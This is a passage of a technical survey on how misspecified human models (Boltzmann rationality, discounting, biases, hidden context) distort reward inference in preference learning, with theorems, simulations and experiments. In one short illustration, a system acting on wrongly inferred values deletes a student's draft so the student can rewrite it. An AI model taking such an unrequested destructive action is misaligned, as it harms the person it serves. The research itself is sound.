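No human model is exactly right, so designers of preference learners need to know how much accuracy is enough. If a nearly correct human model guarantees that the learner infers nearly correct values, engineers can make progress by improving the model. But if slight errors in the model can cause large errors about values, the problem may be insurmountable in practice, as Skalse and Abate (2024) warn in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers have proved results supporting each possibility, mostly because they make different assumptions about the possible reward functions.

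### A small error in the worst place

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in a human model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from real behaviour:

D = Σ P(c) · ln(P(c) / Q(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that the person chooses c, and Q(c) is the probability that the human model assigns to c given the person's true reward function. If the two always match, D is zero.

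The doughnut buyer, for example, values fruit 1 point above doughnuts but buys doughnuts on nine evenings out of ten. Under the Boltzmann formula with beta at 1, someone with these values would buy doughnuts only 27% of the time, so D is about 0.89. Unlike the misfit, which is zero for this buyer, D depends on the true rewards, so an engineer who doesn't know them can't calculate it.

The learner can be badly wrong about rewards even when D is tiny. Hong and colleagues prove that for any set of observed choices from a continuous range, there is a hypothetical person whose D is as small as you like but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

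In a version of their example, someone pours an amount of milk a, from 0 (none) to 1 (a full jug). The reward is aᶿ · (1 − a)¹⁻ᶿ, so a person with θ near 0 likes to pour very little and one with θ near 1 likes to pour a lot. The learner sees one pour of 0.9 and infers that θ is near 1.

Now suppose that people with θ near 0 are a billion times more likely than the model expects to pour an amount within half a trillionth of 0.9. That range is so narrow that they pour an amount in it only about once in 1,500 pours, and D is about 0.01. But a pour of exactly 0.9 is now overwhelming evidence that the person likes very little milk, and the learner has inferred the opposite.

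Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. The proof depends on choosing the person after seeing the data and placing the habit exactly where the observed choices are. The data are also unrepresentative, because this person usually pours less than half a jug.

### When the error stays bounded

The same paper proves a more encouraging result for human models that are strongly log-concave. Under such a model, the log-probability of any choice, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number c. The choices then have a single best explanation, and they become steadily less probable as the assumed rewards move away from it. On average,

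squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is averaged over the situations the person meets.

The proof for unlimited data starts from the fact that no model can predict choices better than their actual frequencies do, so the inferred rewards can beat the true ones by at most D in average log-probability. If the two sets of rewards are a distance d apart, the curvature makes the average log-probability under the true rewards lower by at least (c/2) · d². Therefore (c/2) · d² cannot exceed D.

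The doughnut buyer satisfies this bound. For a Boltzmann model with two options, c is the minimum of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of them. If the learner considers reward gaps of up to 3 points, c is 0.045 and the bound on the squared error is about 39. The actual squared error is about 10, because the learner puts doughnuts 2.2 points ahead when they are really 1 point behind. The theorem doesn't help this buyer because D is already large.

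The bound can be loose even when D is small. If the learner considers gaps of up to 5 points, c falls to 0.0066. A D of 0.01 then allows an error of about 1.7 points, enough to reverse the buyer's preference.

Log-concavity can also fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up is the best action when a reward parameter θ is from 0 to 4 or from 6 to 10, but not in between. This could happen if moving up led to a choice of two prizes, one worth θ and the other worth 10 − θ, while another direction led to a prize worth 6. A learner that sees the person move up can explain it by either a low or a high θ, and a slight error in the human model could make it choose the wrong one.

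### Experiments with better and worse models

In 2022, Hong and colleagues also tested whether reward error tracks D for more ordinary biases. In one set of simulations, a person crosses a grid towards a goal worth 3, with lava on the way and a closer stopping point worth 1. Moves go in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner infers the goal's value from the moves of someone who underestimates the risk of slipping or gives too little weight to later rewards. In all three grid layouts, a small D went with a small reward error.

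They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner infers the pad's position from the player's steering. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed or had not finished learning the game.

They then collected games from ten people, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways, apparently because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players and treated it as the true human policy. They gave the learner a series of human models that mixed near-optimal play with increasing amounts of the network's play. The reward error fell as the mixture came closer to the network's policy.

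This is good evidence that moderate errors need not be disastrous. But each improved model included more of the correct model, and real progress in psychology may be less orderly. For example, a new model might correct one bias but leave another that the first bias had been cancelling out. The learner also had only one number to infer in each experiment, which matters a great deal.

### Which errors are tolerable

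In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) allow the true reward function to be any assignment of rewards to situations, actions and outcomes. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. A reward function that puts fruit 0.01 points ahead of doughnuts is numerically close to one that puts it 0.01 behind, but maximizing them leads to opposite choices.

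Their own measure ignores differences that never affect which policy is better, including differences of scale. It is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions score close to 0.5, so an error of 0.5 is about what a learner would get by picking a reward function at random.

Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann learner tolerates a bias exactly when the biased person acts like a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward function. The doughnut buyer acts like a Boltzmann-rational person with the opposite tastes, so this bias is not tolerable. Applied to particular mistakes in the Boltzmann model, their results are:

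| What the human model gets wrong | How large the error about rewards can be |
|---|---|
| Beta, by any amount | 0 |
| The discount factor, by any amount | At least 0.5 |
| The consequences of actions, by any amount | At least 0.5 |
| Choice probabilities, by a small amount in any direction | Almost 1 |

A wrong beta is harmless because it only rescales the rewards, a result Skalse and Abate take from their earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In the maximum causal entropy model, a person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, and the learner can likewise be wrong about the size of the bonus and still rank every policy correctly. The two models are equally fragile on the remaining rows.

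A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no such tolerance. If someone always takes fruit, the learner cannot tell whether they prefer doughnuts to yoghurt, so it may get the rest of the ranking wrong even when its human model is correct.

A slightly wrong discount factor can lead the learner to give wrong advice. Suppose a training course takes 100 points of effort this week and brings a benefit of 110 points next week. With a discount factor of 0.92, the course is worth 0.92 × 110 − 100 = 1.2 points. A slightly more short-sighted person, with a discount factor of 0.90, values it at −1 point and usually skips it. A learner that assumes 0.92 infers from this that the benefit is 107.6 points. If the person would want to weigh next week at 0.92, the learner underestimates the benefit by only 2.4 points but wrongly advises skipping the course.

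After discounting, the course's costs and benefits are large and nearly equal, so a small change in the discount factor can reverse the decision about whether to take it. If the discount factors were closer together, larger costs and benefits would produce the same reversal. Small errors about the consequences of actions can also reverse a decision. A bet that wins 1,000 points or loses 998 is worth 1 point on average if the chance of winning is 50%, but about −19 points if it is 49%.

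The last row of the table concerns people who are almost indifferent. With beta at 1, a person who values fruit 0.001 points above doughnuts chooses it 50.025% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975% of the time. A tiny error in the model's probabilities can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The reversal matters little if beta is 1, since such a person hardly cares which food they get, but it matters much more if beta is 0.001, because the same choices then come from someone who values fruit a full point more and chooses carelessly.

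This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who prove that the error in the human model grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor. Together with their other theorem, this limits the error about rewards. But they assume that only one reward function fits the data best, and their experiments leave only one number unknown. A learner that already knew the cost and benefit of everything except one goal would have little room to infer large rewards that cancel out. Their bound is also very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows D to be as high as 500, while the doughnut buyer's D was 0.89.

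Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one is not excluded. How far their results apply to real people therefore depends on how often large benefits and drawbacks nearly cancel out, as they may in exercise, study and saving.

The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this mistake can be catastrophic. For instance, if the shop had sold out of fruit, buying doughnuts is no evidence that the person prefers them to fruit.

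### When the human model is right but not enough

Hyperbolic discounters cause problems even for a learner that knows exactly how they discount. In their work on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits at the step after that have a reward of 30. The person divides each reward by one plus the delay, so the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

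What they do depends on how they handle this change of mind. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, so they join and exercise. A naive person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. Exponential discounting, which multiplies value by the same factor at every step, is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

Suppose the learner knows that the person is naive and usually sees them join and then go home. This behavior fits equally well with a second reward function, in which joining is worth 1 point, exercising is worth −1, and the later benefits are worth nothing. The values of the choices are again 1 for joining and −1 for exercising, so even the probabilities of occasional lapses are the same. A coach who gives every period equal weight should urge a person with the first reward function to exercise, for a total of 13 points, and let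 a person with the second go home.

Skalse and Abate prove that a rival reward function like this exists in almost any environment, whatever the person really values. The theorem excludes only the case where the person and the coach discount the first step of delay alike, and even then the problem arises in some environments. They leave open what happens when the learner also has the wrong discount function.

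### Why testers look for the worst case

The worst cases above depend on a coincidence, such as a habit that appears exactly where the learner observes behavior, or a drawback that almost equals a benefit. There is no reason to expect most biases to coincide with a learner's weak points, so simulations with ordinary biases can give reassuring results even though the worst-case theorems are true. Skalse and Abate point out that a single pair of reward functions is enough to break their guarantee, even if the learner does well on most others.

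They suggest studying likely cases instead. If the true reward function probably belongs to some set, such as fairly simple functions, researchers could try to prove that the human model is safe within that set. The learner would also have to choose from the set, and researchers would have to justify the claim that people's values belong to it.

A tester still has good reasons to look for the worst case. An average over simulated people depends on which biases the tester thought to include. The coincidences may also be deliberate, as when a shop puts doughnuts by the till, where people make their choices. A system that acts on inferred rewards also favours whatever scores highest, so it is more likely to pick options the learner has overrated.

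Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their bound when its assumptions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences that nobody notices. They also note that some environments amplify small differences between reward functions, so a small reward error does not guarantee small regret.

### Pooling moods and people

A human model can also be wrong by leaving out a factor that affects choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such a factor hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. It may be the annotator's identity, the standard they were told to apply, or their mood.

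A standard reward model trained on such data provably ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of options is compared equally often.

Suppose the doughnut buyer is calm on 60% of evenings and tempted on the other 40%. When calm, they rank fruit first, doughnuts second and yoghurt last. When tempted, they rank doughnuts first, yoghurt second and fruit last. The learner sees the buyer's choices but not their mood.

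| Option | Wins against fruit | Wins against doughnuts | Wins against yoghurt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Doughnuts | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Yoghurt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learner ranks doughnuts first, even though the person prefers fruit to each of the other options on most evenings. If the tester had offered only fruit and doughnuts, the learner would have ranked fruit first. Doughnuts rank higher because the person prefers them to yoghurt in both moods, which is irrelevant to whether the person prefers them to fruit. This failure does show in the fit, because the Boltzmann model predicts that the person chooses doughnuts over fruit 58% of the time, when the real figure is 40%.

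The arithmetic is the same if the 60% and 40% are two groups of annotators. The larger group could then get the result it wants by lying. If its members claimed to prefer yoghurt to doughnuts, the average for doughnuts would fall to 40% and fruit would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Pooling people's comparisons also discards how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly high-income students who don't want to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying, then including it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average. But 80% of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it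 out. They propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, to make such disagreements visible.

### People who are still learning

Someone new to a town may choose bad cafés because they haven't found the good ones. A learner that treats the person's behaviour as fixed will mistake these early choices for preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer under two assumptions about how the person improves.

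One assumption is that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average reward they lose per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well by predicting that the best café is the one where the person last ate. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer loses at most 1 point more in total than the person. If the person loses at most 100 points over 10,000 lunches, the observer loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per lunch.

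But the observer may learn nothing about the other cafés, which matters if the favourite one closes. A person who always eats at the same café may think that all the cafés are equally good or that the rest are terrible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that in this case no method can guarantee that the error for the full set of rewards will shrink.

The other assumption is that the person follows the Boltzmann formula using their current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the truth quickly enough. The observer can then convert the share of visits to each café into rewards. Suppose one café is 1 point better than another and beta is 1. The person chooses evenly for the first ten lunches, then learns the true difference and chooses the better café 73% of the time. On average, the observer infers a gap of about 0.89 points after 100 lunches and 0.99 after 1,000, because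 the first ten choices make up a smaller share of the record.

This guarantee requires the observer to know beta and a fixed reference point for the rewards, such as their sum. The person must also try every option at least once, and the bound weakens if they rarely choose some options. Similar guarantees for matching the person's best choice or their full Boltzmann policy remain conjectures.

Both assumptions exclude people whose mistakes persist. The café visitor caught in the confirmation trap loses the same amount on average at every lunch, so they are not a no-regret learner, and their estimates never approach the truth. An observer who predicts that the last café the visitor chose is the best one will be wrong for as long as the visitor is trapped.

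## Simulations in which the person's bias is known

We know that the café visitor in the confirmation trap is eating at an inferior café only because the experimenters set the quality of each café and programmed the visitor's bias. In a simulation like this, the tester can score the learner's inferences against those known settings.

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan give two reasons for preferring simulations to experiments with people. Experimenters can't assign someone a single bias, because people have a mix of them, including some that psychologists have yet to discover. Experimenters also have no independent record of what participants want, because biases can distort what participants report.

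The drawback of simulation is that it reduces a bias to a formula. A simulated short-sighted person looks the same number of steps ahead in every situation, whereas a real one may plan holidays a year in advance but not plan lunch at all. A failure in simulation proves that a bias can mislead the learner, but not that anybody has that bias.

### Biases as changes to a planning formula

A rational planner in these simulations follows the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation to the best available combination of immediate reward and later value:

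V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′))

Here s is the situation, a is the action, P is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. Chan and colleagues changed one part of the formula at a time to produce seven biases, plus ordinary Boltzmann noise:

| Part changed | Name | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Boltzmann noise | Usually but not always takes the best action |
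| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable the results of actions are |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Expects good or bad outcomes too often |
| Rewards | Prospect bias | Responds less and less to larger gains and losses, and weighs losses differently |
| Sum of present and later reward | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discount factor | Myopic discounting | Gives later rewards too little weight |
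| Number of steps planned | Short horizon | Ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |
| Form of discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

The first tests of these planners used 20 small random environments, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed up to 30 steps of behaviour at a time and updated its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better.

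### Why a known bias can help

When the learner knew exactly how the person planned, Boltzmann noise and each of the seven biases except prospect bias could make its inferences better than they were for a perfectly rational person. A fairly strong optimism bias helped most.

A rational person may behave the same way under many different reward functions. Someone who always picks the best option takes fruit whether they value it 1 point or 3 points above doughnuts. With beta at 1, a Boltzmann-rational person takes fruit 73% of the time if the gap is 1 point and 95% of the time if it is 3, so a learner that knows beta can work out the gap. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments rational behaviour reveals nothing about which of the candidate reward functions is correct, while the Boltzmann policy identifies it exactly.

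Their driving simulation shows the same effect when the driver is biased. The driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which has two slower cars in it, without losing speed. The four candidate reward functions differ only in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the cars under all four. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but otherwise leaves the road to overtake the front car.

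With four equally likely candidates, a learner with no observations has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. Watching the seven-step driver reduced the loss only to 1.383, compared with 0.824 for the five-step driver and 0.690 for the three-step driver. The last two values are almost exactly what one would expect if leaving the road separates one candidate from the other three at five steps and splits them two and two at three steps.

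These results depend on the right degree of bias. Many other settings, particularly extreme ones, made inference worse. The learner also needed a correct model of the bias, which nobody has for a real person. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but they did not test this on people. Acting short-sightedly can also be dangerous, as with the driver who leaves the road.

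### The walker who cannot see far enough

Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume Boltzmann rationality with beta at 10, whatever the person's real bias. This harmed the learner's inferences about preferences far more than the biases had when the learner modelled them correctly. In some cases, the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

The short-sighted walker on the grid illustrates how this happens. The grid has five rows and five columns, and each step goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. The walker loses 10 points for falling into a hole, and two squares give rewards between 0 and 4 points. A walker who plans at most four steps ahead cannot take the reward at the top into account, so they go to the one at the bottom.

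To see why the prior can be better, treat the walk as a single choice between the two rewards and ignore distance and slips. If each reward is a whole number from 0 to 4, there are 25 possible pairs, and a learner with no data gives each a probability of 4%. Suppose that the top reward is really worth 4 and the bottom one 1. When the walker goes down, the Boltzmann learner calculates that a person with these rewards would do so with probability

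1 / (1 + exp(10 · (4 − 1)))

which is about one in ten trillion. After one walk, the learner has practically ruled out the truth, and its log loss has risen from 3.2 to about 32.5. If a robot then fetches the bottom reward on the walker's behalf, it loses them 3 points.

The learner infers only that the top reward can't be worth much more than the bottom one, not that the walker dislikes it. But the walk gives no evidence about the top reward. A learner told how far the walker could see would infer only that the bottom reward was above zero, which would leave 20 of the 25 pairs possible, including the true one.

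With the right model, the same bias can be useful. In another example, the large reward is worth 4 and the small one either 1 or 0. A rational walker goes around a hole towards the large reward in both cases. A walker who plans five steps ahead goes for the small reward only if it is worth something, so this walker's choice shows whether it is worth 1 or 0.

The learner could benefit from an imperfect model of the person's bias. In many of the simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that confused a short horizon with myopic discounting. A slightly wrong discount factor is dangerous when drawbacks and benefits nearly cancel out, which probably happens rarely in random environments. The later simulations by Hong and colleagues were similarly tolerant of model errors.

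### What tuning beta can and cannot repair

A simpler remedy is to keep the Boltzmann model and estimate beta for each kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues tested this in 2022 with simulated people on a grid of coloured tiles. The learner had to infer the value of each of four colours. The simulated people demonstrated a route, compared two routes, or chose when to stop a robot following a route.

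Three learners received the same feedback. The default learner set beta to 1. The fitted learner estimated beta from a calibration phase in which the person pursued known reward functions. The oracle learner used the person's true beta or, in the tests with biased people, a perfect model of the bias. Regret was 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for a policy no better than random.

For people who were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted learner did about as well as the oracle, and the default learner did much worse when people were noisy. Setting beta too high was more harmful than setting it too low. Suppose a person values fruit 1 point above doughnuts but takes doughnuts by accident. At beta 1, the learner assigns this a probability of 27%. At beta 10, it assigns a probability of less than one in 20,000, so it is more likely to infer that the person prefers doughnuts.

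Skalse and Abate show that a wrong beta only rescales the inferred rewards, and so should be harmless, if the person's policy is completely known and the rewards can take any scale. Here the learner had only five pieces of feedback, and every candidate reward function had the same overall size, so rescaling could not compensate for the wrong beta.

Tuning beta also helped when the demonstrators were short-sighted or had extremal bias. In a test that combined these two biases, regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 for the fitted one and 0.05 for the oracle, with standard errors of about 0.1. Much of the benefit seems to come from reducing overconfidence. For short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the default beta to 0.5 narrowed the gap between the default and fitted learners, and raising it to 5 widened the gap.

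Ghosal and colleagues looked for the limits of this remedy by comparing each biased policy with the Boltzmann policies for many other reward functions. Tuning failed when all the reward functions fitted the biased policy about equally well, which made the true one hard to identify. They all fitted badly when the bias was extreme optimism or pessimism, but well when it was extreme short-sightedness, so an engineer who checked only the fit would have missed the problem in that case.

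The doughnut buyer shows the effect of tuning beta when a bias reverses a preference. Suppose calibration shows that the buyer values fruit 1 point more but takes doughnuts 90% of the time. The best-fitting beta is −2.2. If the learner allows only positive values, the estimate falls towards 0 and the learner stops using the purchases as evidence. It no longer infers that the buyer prefers doughnuts, but it doesn't infer that they prefer fruit either.

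Sometimes the learner can avoid a bias by asking for a different kind of feedback. A person who misjudges where their actions will lead may demonstrate a poor route but can still compare two completed routes correctly. The best kind of feedback also depends on how noisy people's choices are. When everyone had the same low beta, meaning very noisy choices, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, because a noisy demonstrator can choose from many routes that reveal little about their preferences.

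Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons each under five assigned reward functions. They demonstrated routes by steering with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and their marker kept sliding if they pressed nothing. The researchers estimated beta from four of the reward functions and tested the learner on the fifth.

Tuning beta improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and, more clearly, inference when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The result is encouraging, but it applies more to clumsy demonstrations than to temptation or false beliefs, because the researchers deliberately made the steering difficult. The 35 trials also came from only seven people, so the p-values may overstate the evidence.

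### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

A designer could try to learn a human model from data instead of choosing one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. A learner that attributes the lateness to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A system acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

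The no-free-lunch theorem rules out learning the planner without assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which lets the learner combine evidence from many tasks. This assumption doesn't rule out the negated pair, in which the person has the opposite values and always pursues them badly, so they also assume either that the learner knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

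Both versions use a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The researchers can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

When some rewards are known, the learner trains the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then infers the rewards in 1,000 others. When none are known, it trains the network to imitate an optimal planner on simulated tasks, uses it to make an initial guess at the person's rewards, and then adjusts the network and that guess together.

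The simulated people were an optimal planner and five biased ones: short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, and two hyperbolic discounters, one of whom foresaw temptation. Each came in a version with Boltzmann noise and a version without. The table gives the reward that a system earned by acting on the inferred values, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the people in each group:

| Learner | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
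|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts near optimal, then learns the planner | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planning formula, nothing learned about the bias | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner gave the best average results, but without noise it did no better than assuming optimal behaviour. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because most of the simulated people eventually reached the best square, so a learner that assumed they preferred wherever they ended up was usually right. Random maps evidently contain few places where a bias leads someone to end up at a worse square. An adversarial test would consist mainly of such places, and might have shown a larger benefit from learning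 the planner.

Shah and colleagues conclude that replacing an exact planner with a neural network loses far more reward than learning the bias gains. For an optimal person, the exact formula earned 98% of the maximum reward, compared with 87% for the network that learned from known rewards. But this conclusion holds only for simulated people whose behavior has no noise. The exact formula earned about 9% for two of the noisy people and averaged well below either learning method overall. The results suggest that a designer would want both an accurate planner and a way to learn how people depart from it.

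One control left out the step that trains the network to imitate an optimal planner. The learner then predicted behaviour better but recovered almost nothing about the person's values. For the optimal person, its accuracy on new maps rose from 64% to 72%, while the reward it earned fell from 88% of the maximum to 3%. The no-free-lunch theorem explains how prediction can improve while the inferred values get worse.

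So the study accepts the theorem's conclusion that a normative assumption is needed and looks for one that designers would find acceptable. Assuming that people are close to optimal excludes the negated pair, but it doesn't fit the doughnut buyer, whose choice at the shop is far from optimal. Knowing the person's rewards in other situations helps more. If the learner knew that the buyer had regretted taking the nearest snack in a hundred other shops, it could infer the same mistake here without anyone having to write down a theory of temptation.

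But the known rewards can't be inferred from the buyer's choices, so someone has to supply them. The best candidates are cases where people already agree about what someone wanted, such as the embarrassed spelling bee contestant. Labelling these may well be easier than specifying how people plan. The learned planner may not carry over to disputed cases, though, because people may use different shortcuts in different kinds of task. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this. They tested only grids, with thousands of complete policies that no real person could supply.

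### Simulated teachers for comparisons

Researchers who train robots on pairwise comparisons need simulated people too, because real ones are too slow for testing many algorithms. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, offer a standard set of six simulated teachers. Each watches two short clips of a robot and picks one according to a reward function that the tester knows:

- Oracle always picks the clip with more total reward.
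- Stoc follows the Boltzmann formula with beta at 1.
- Mistake gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- Skip refuses to answer if neither clip is good enough.
- Equal calls it a tie if the clips are close.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of a clip, so that a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms on two walking tasks and two tasks for a robot arm. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, perhaps because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips gives the learner little information.

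Learners do poorly with Mistake because it errs far more often than a Boltzmann model predicts. If one clip is 10 points better, the model with beta at 1 predicts a wrong answer about once in 22,000 comparisons, but this teacher gives one in ten. The learner must distort its rewards to account for these errors. Even so, Mistake is equally likely to err in either direction, so the better clip would still win most comparisons. Of the six teachers, only Myopic has a systematic bias that can make it consistently prefer the worse clip. An algorithm could therefore do well on most of B-Pref and still mistake a systematic bias like the doughnut buyer's for a true preference.

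The teachers may also be unrealistic because all six judge a clip by adding up its rewards, whatever their settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence that people's judgements depend more on regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. For example, a robot that starts beside its goal and wanders about may collect more reward than one that starts far away and heads straight for it, but a person may still prefer the second clip. A learner that passes a test with these teachers could therefore infer the wrong preferences from people who have no bias.

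### Newer simulations of attention and foresight

More recent work builds specific findings from psychology into the planner. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who plan as if objects they haven't noticed don't exist. Each driver had a different combination of biases towards noticing or ignoring traffic cones, ice and parked cars. The learner was given the rewards and had to infer the biases from 125 drives per driver, the reverse of the usual problem.

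The learner recovered the bias about cones more accurately than the bias about parked cars, even though ignoring a parked car is far more dangerous. This follows from the formula for attention, in which the log-odds of noticing an object equal the reward saved by noticing it, minus 1 point for mental effort, plus the bias. Hitting a cone loses 10 points, so a bias of −9 is enough to make a driver ignore a cone in their path half the time. Hitting a parked car loses 100 points and forfeits the 100-point reward for arriving, so the same effect would require a bias of about −199. Drivers with biases of −20 and −100 both notice the car practically every time, so the learner cannot tell the two biases apart.

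Banerjee and colleagues found that biases with the most serious potential consequences can be the hardest to detect. A tester could expose them by lowering the stakes. If the driver had only a 5% chance of hitting the parked car, noticing it would save about 10 points, so a bias of −20 would usually make the driver ignore it.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, return to the short-sighted walker but let the planning horizon change with the situation. They fitted their model to recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. Its accuracy at predicting the next action in unseen episodes was 65% for pedestrians and 72% for drivers, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes people plan without a limit.

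This is good evidence that real people's foresight varies in ways that a fixed human model doesn't capture. But we can't tell from the games' scoring rules how much each participant cared about points, safety or finishing quickly, so we can't check the inferred rewards against the true ones. Kim and colleagues also report that their model learned a reward function consistent with the standard method's. The more realistic planner therefore improved the predictions without showing that the standard method had been wrong about what people wanted.

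## Experiments with human participants

Like Kim and colleagues, researchers who experiment with people have no record of their participants' true reward functions and need a substitute. They have tried other people's judgements, experimenter-assigned rewards, separate rankings of the same options, random assignment to groups with different beliefs, and the choices participants make when they have more time.

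### Other people's judgements

In 2016, Evans and colleagues compared their learner with people who saw the same behaviour. Their map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. In one episode, a walker takes the shortest route to the café but stops at a doughnut branch on the way. Someone who only wanted a doughnut would have gone to the other branch, which is closer to the start. In another episode, the walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the tempting branch.

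The first experiment had 120 participants. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations of one of the episodes. Participants rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation when the walker ended up with a doughnut, and avoiding temptation when the walker took the long way round. The other explanations included a wish for variety, a liking for long walks and a simple preference for doughnuts.

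The second experiment left out this background. Thirty-one people explained the doughnut episode in their own words, and 40 explained the long route, on a map where the noodle shop was now closed. The model and the participants agreed on the three best explanations of each episode, but false beliefs and ordinary preferences now scored higher than temptation. Perhaps the walker hadn't known that the nearer doughnut branch was open, or had set out for noodles and found the shop closed. The same path can therefore look like weakness of will or an ordinary mistake, depending on what observers know about the walker. Testers who build a temptation into a scenario should check that observers recognise it.

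In the third experiment, 50 people saw three trips, two that ended with doughnuts and one that reached the café by the long route. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, while a version without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of the participants, 54% chose the café.

This match is weaker than it looks. Evans and colleagues give the 54% a margin of error of 7 points, but if 50 people answer once each, 7 points is one standard error and the 95% margin is about 14 points, so the true share could easily be below half. The share who picked the café also doesn't measure how confident people were, since 50 people who were each 59% sure would all pick it. Still, many participants clearly did not assume that the walker preferred whatever the walker chose most often.

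In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) studied a much larger set of judgements by asking participants to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, X. If the items are sweets, someone who takes a single X over a bag of four other sweets probably likes X a lot, but someone who takes a bag containing X and three other sweets over a single sweet may just want more sweets. A model that used the Boltzmann formula in reverse predicted rankings in line with the participants'. In another experiment, participants did not expect choosers to pick the best option every time.

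If people infer preferences much as a preference learner does, they may also share its mistakes. Agreement with human judges is therefore limited evidence that a learner is right, especially about a bias that few people would recognise. Evans and colleagues wrote that later work should prioritise finding alternatives to human judgement.

### Rewards that the experimenter assigns

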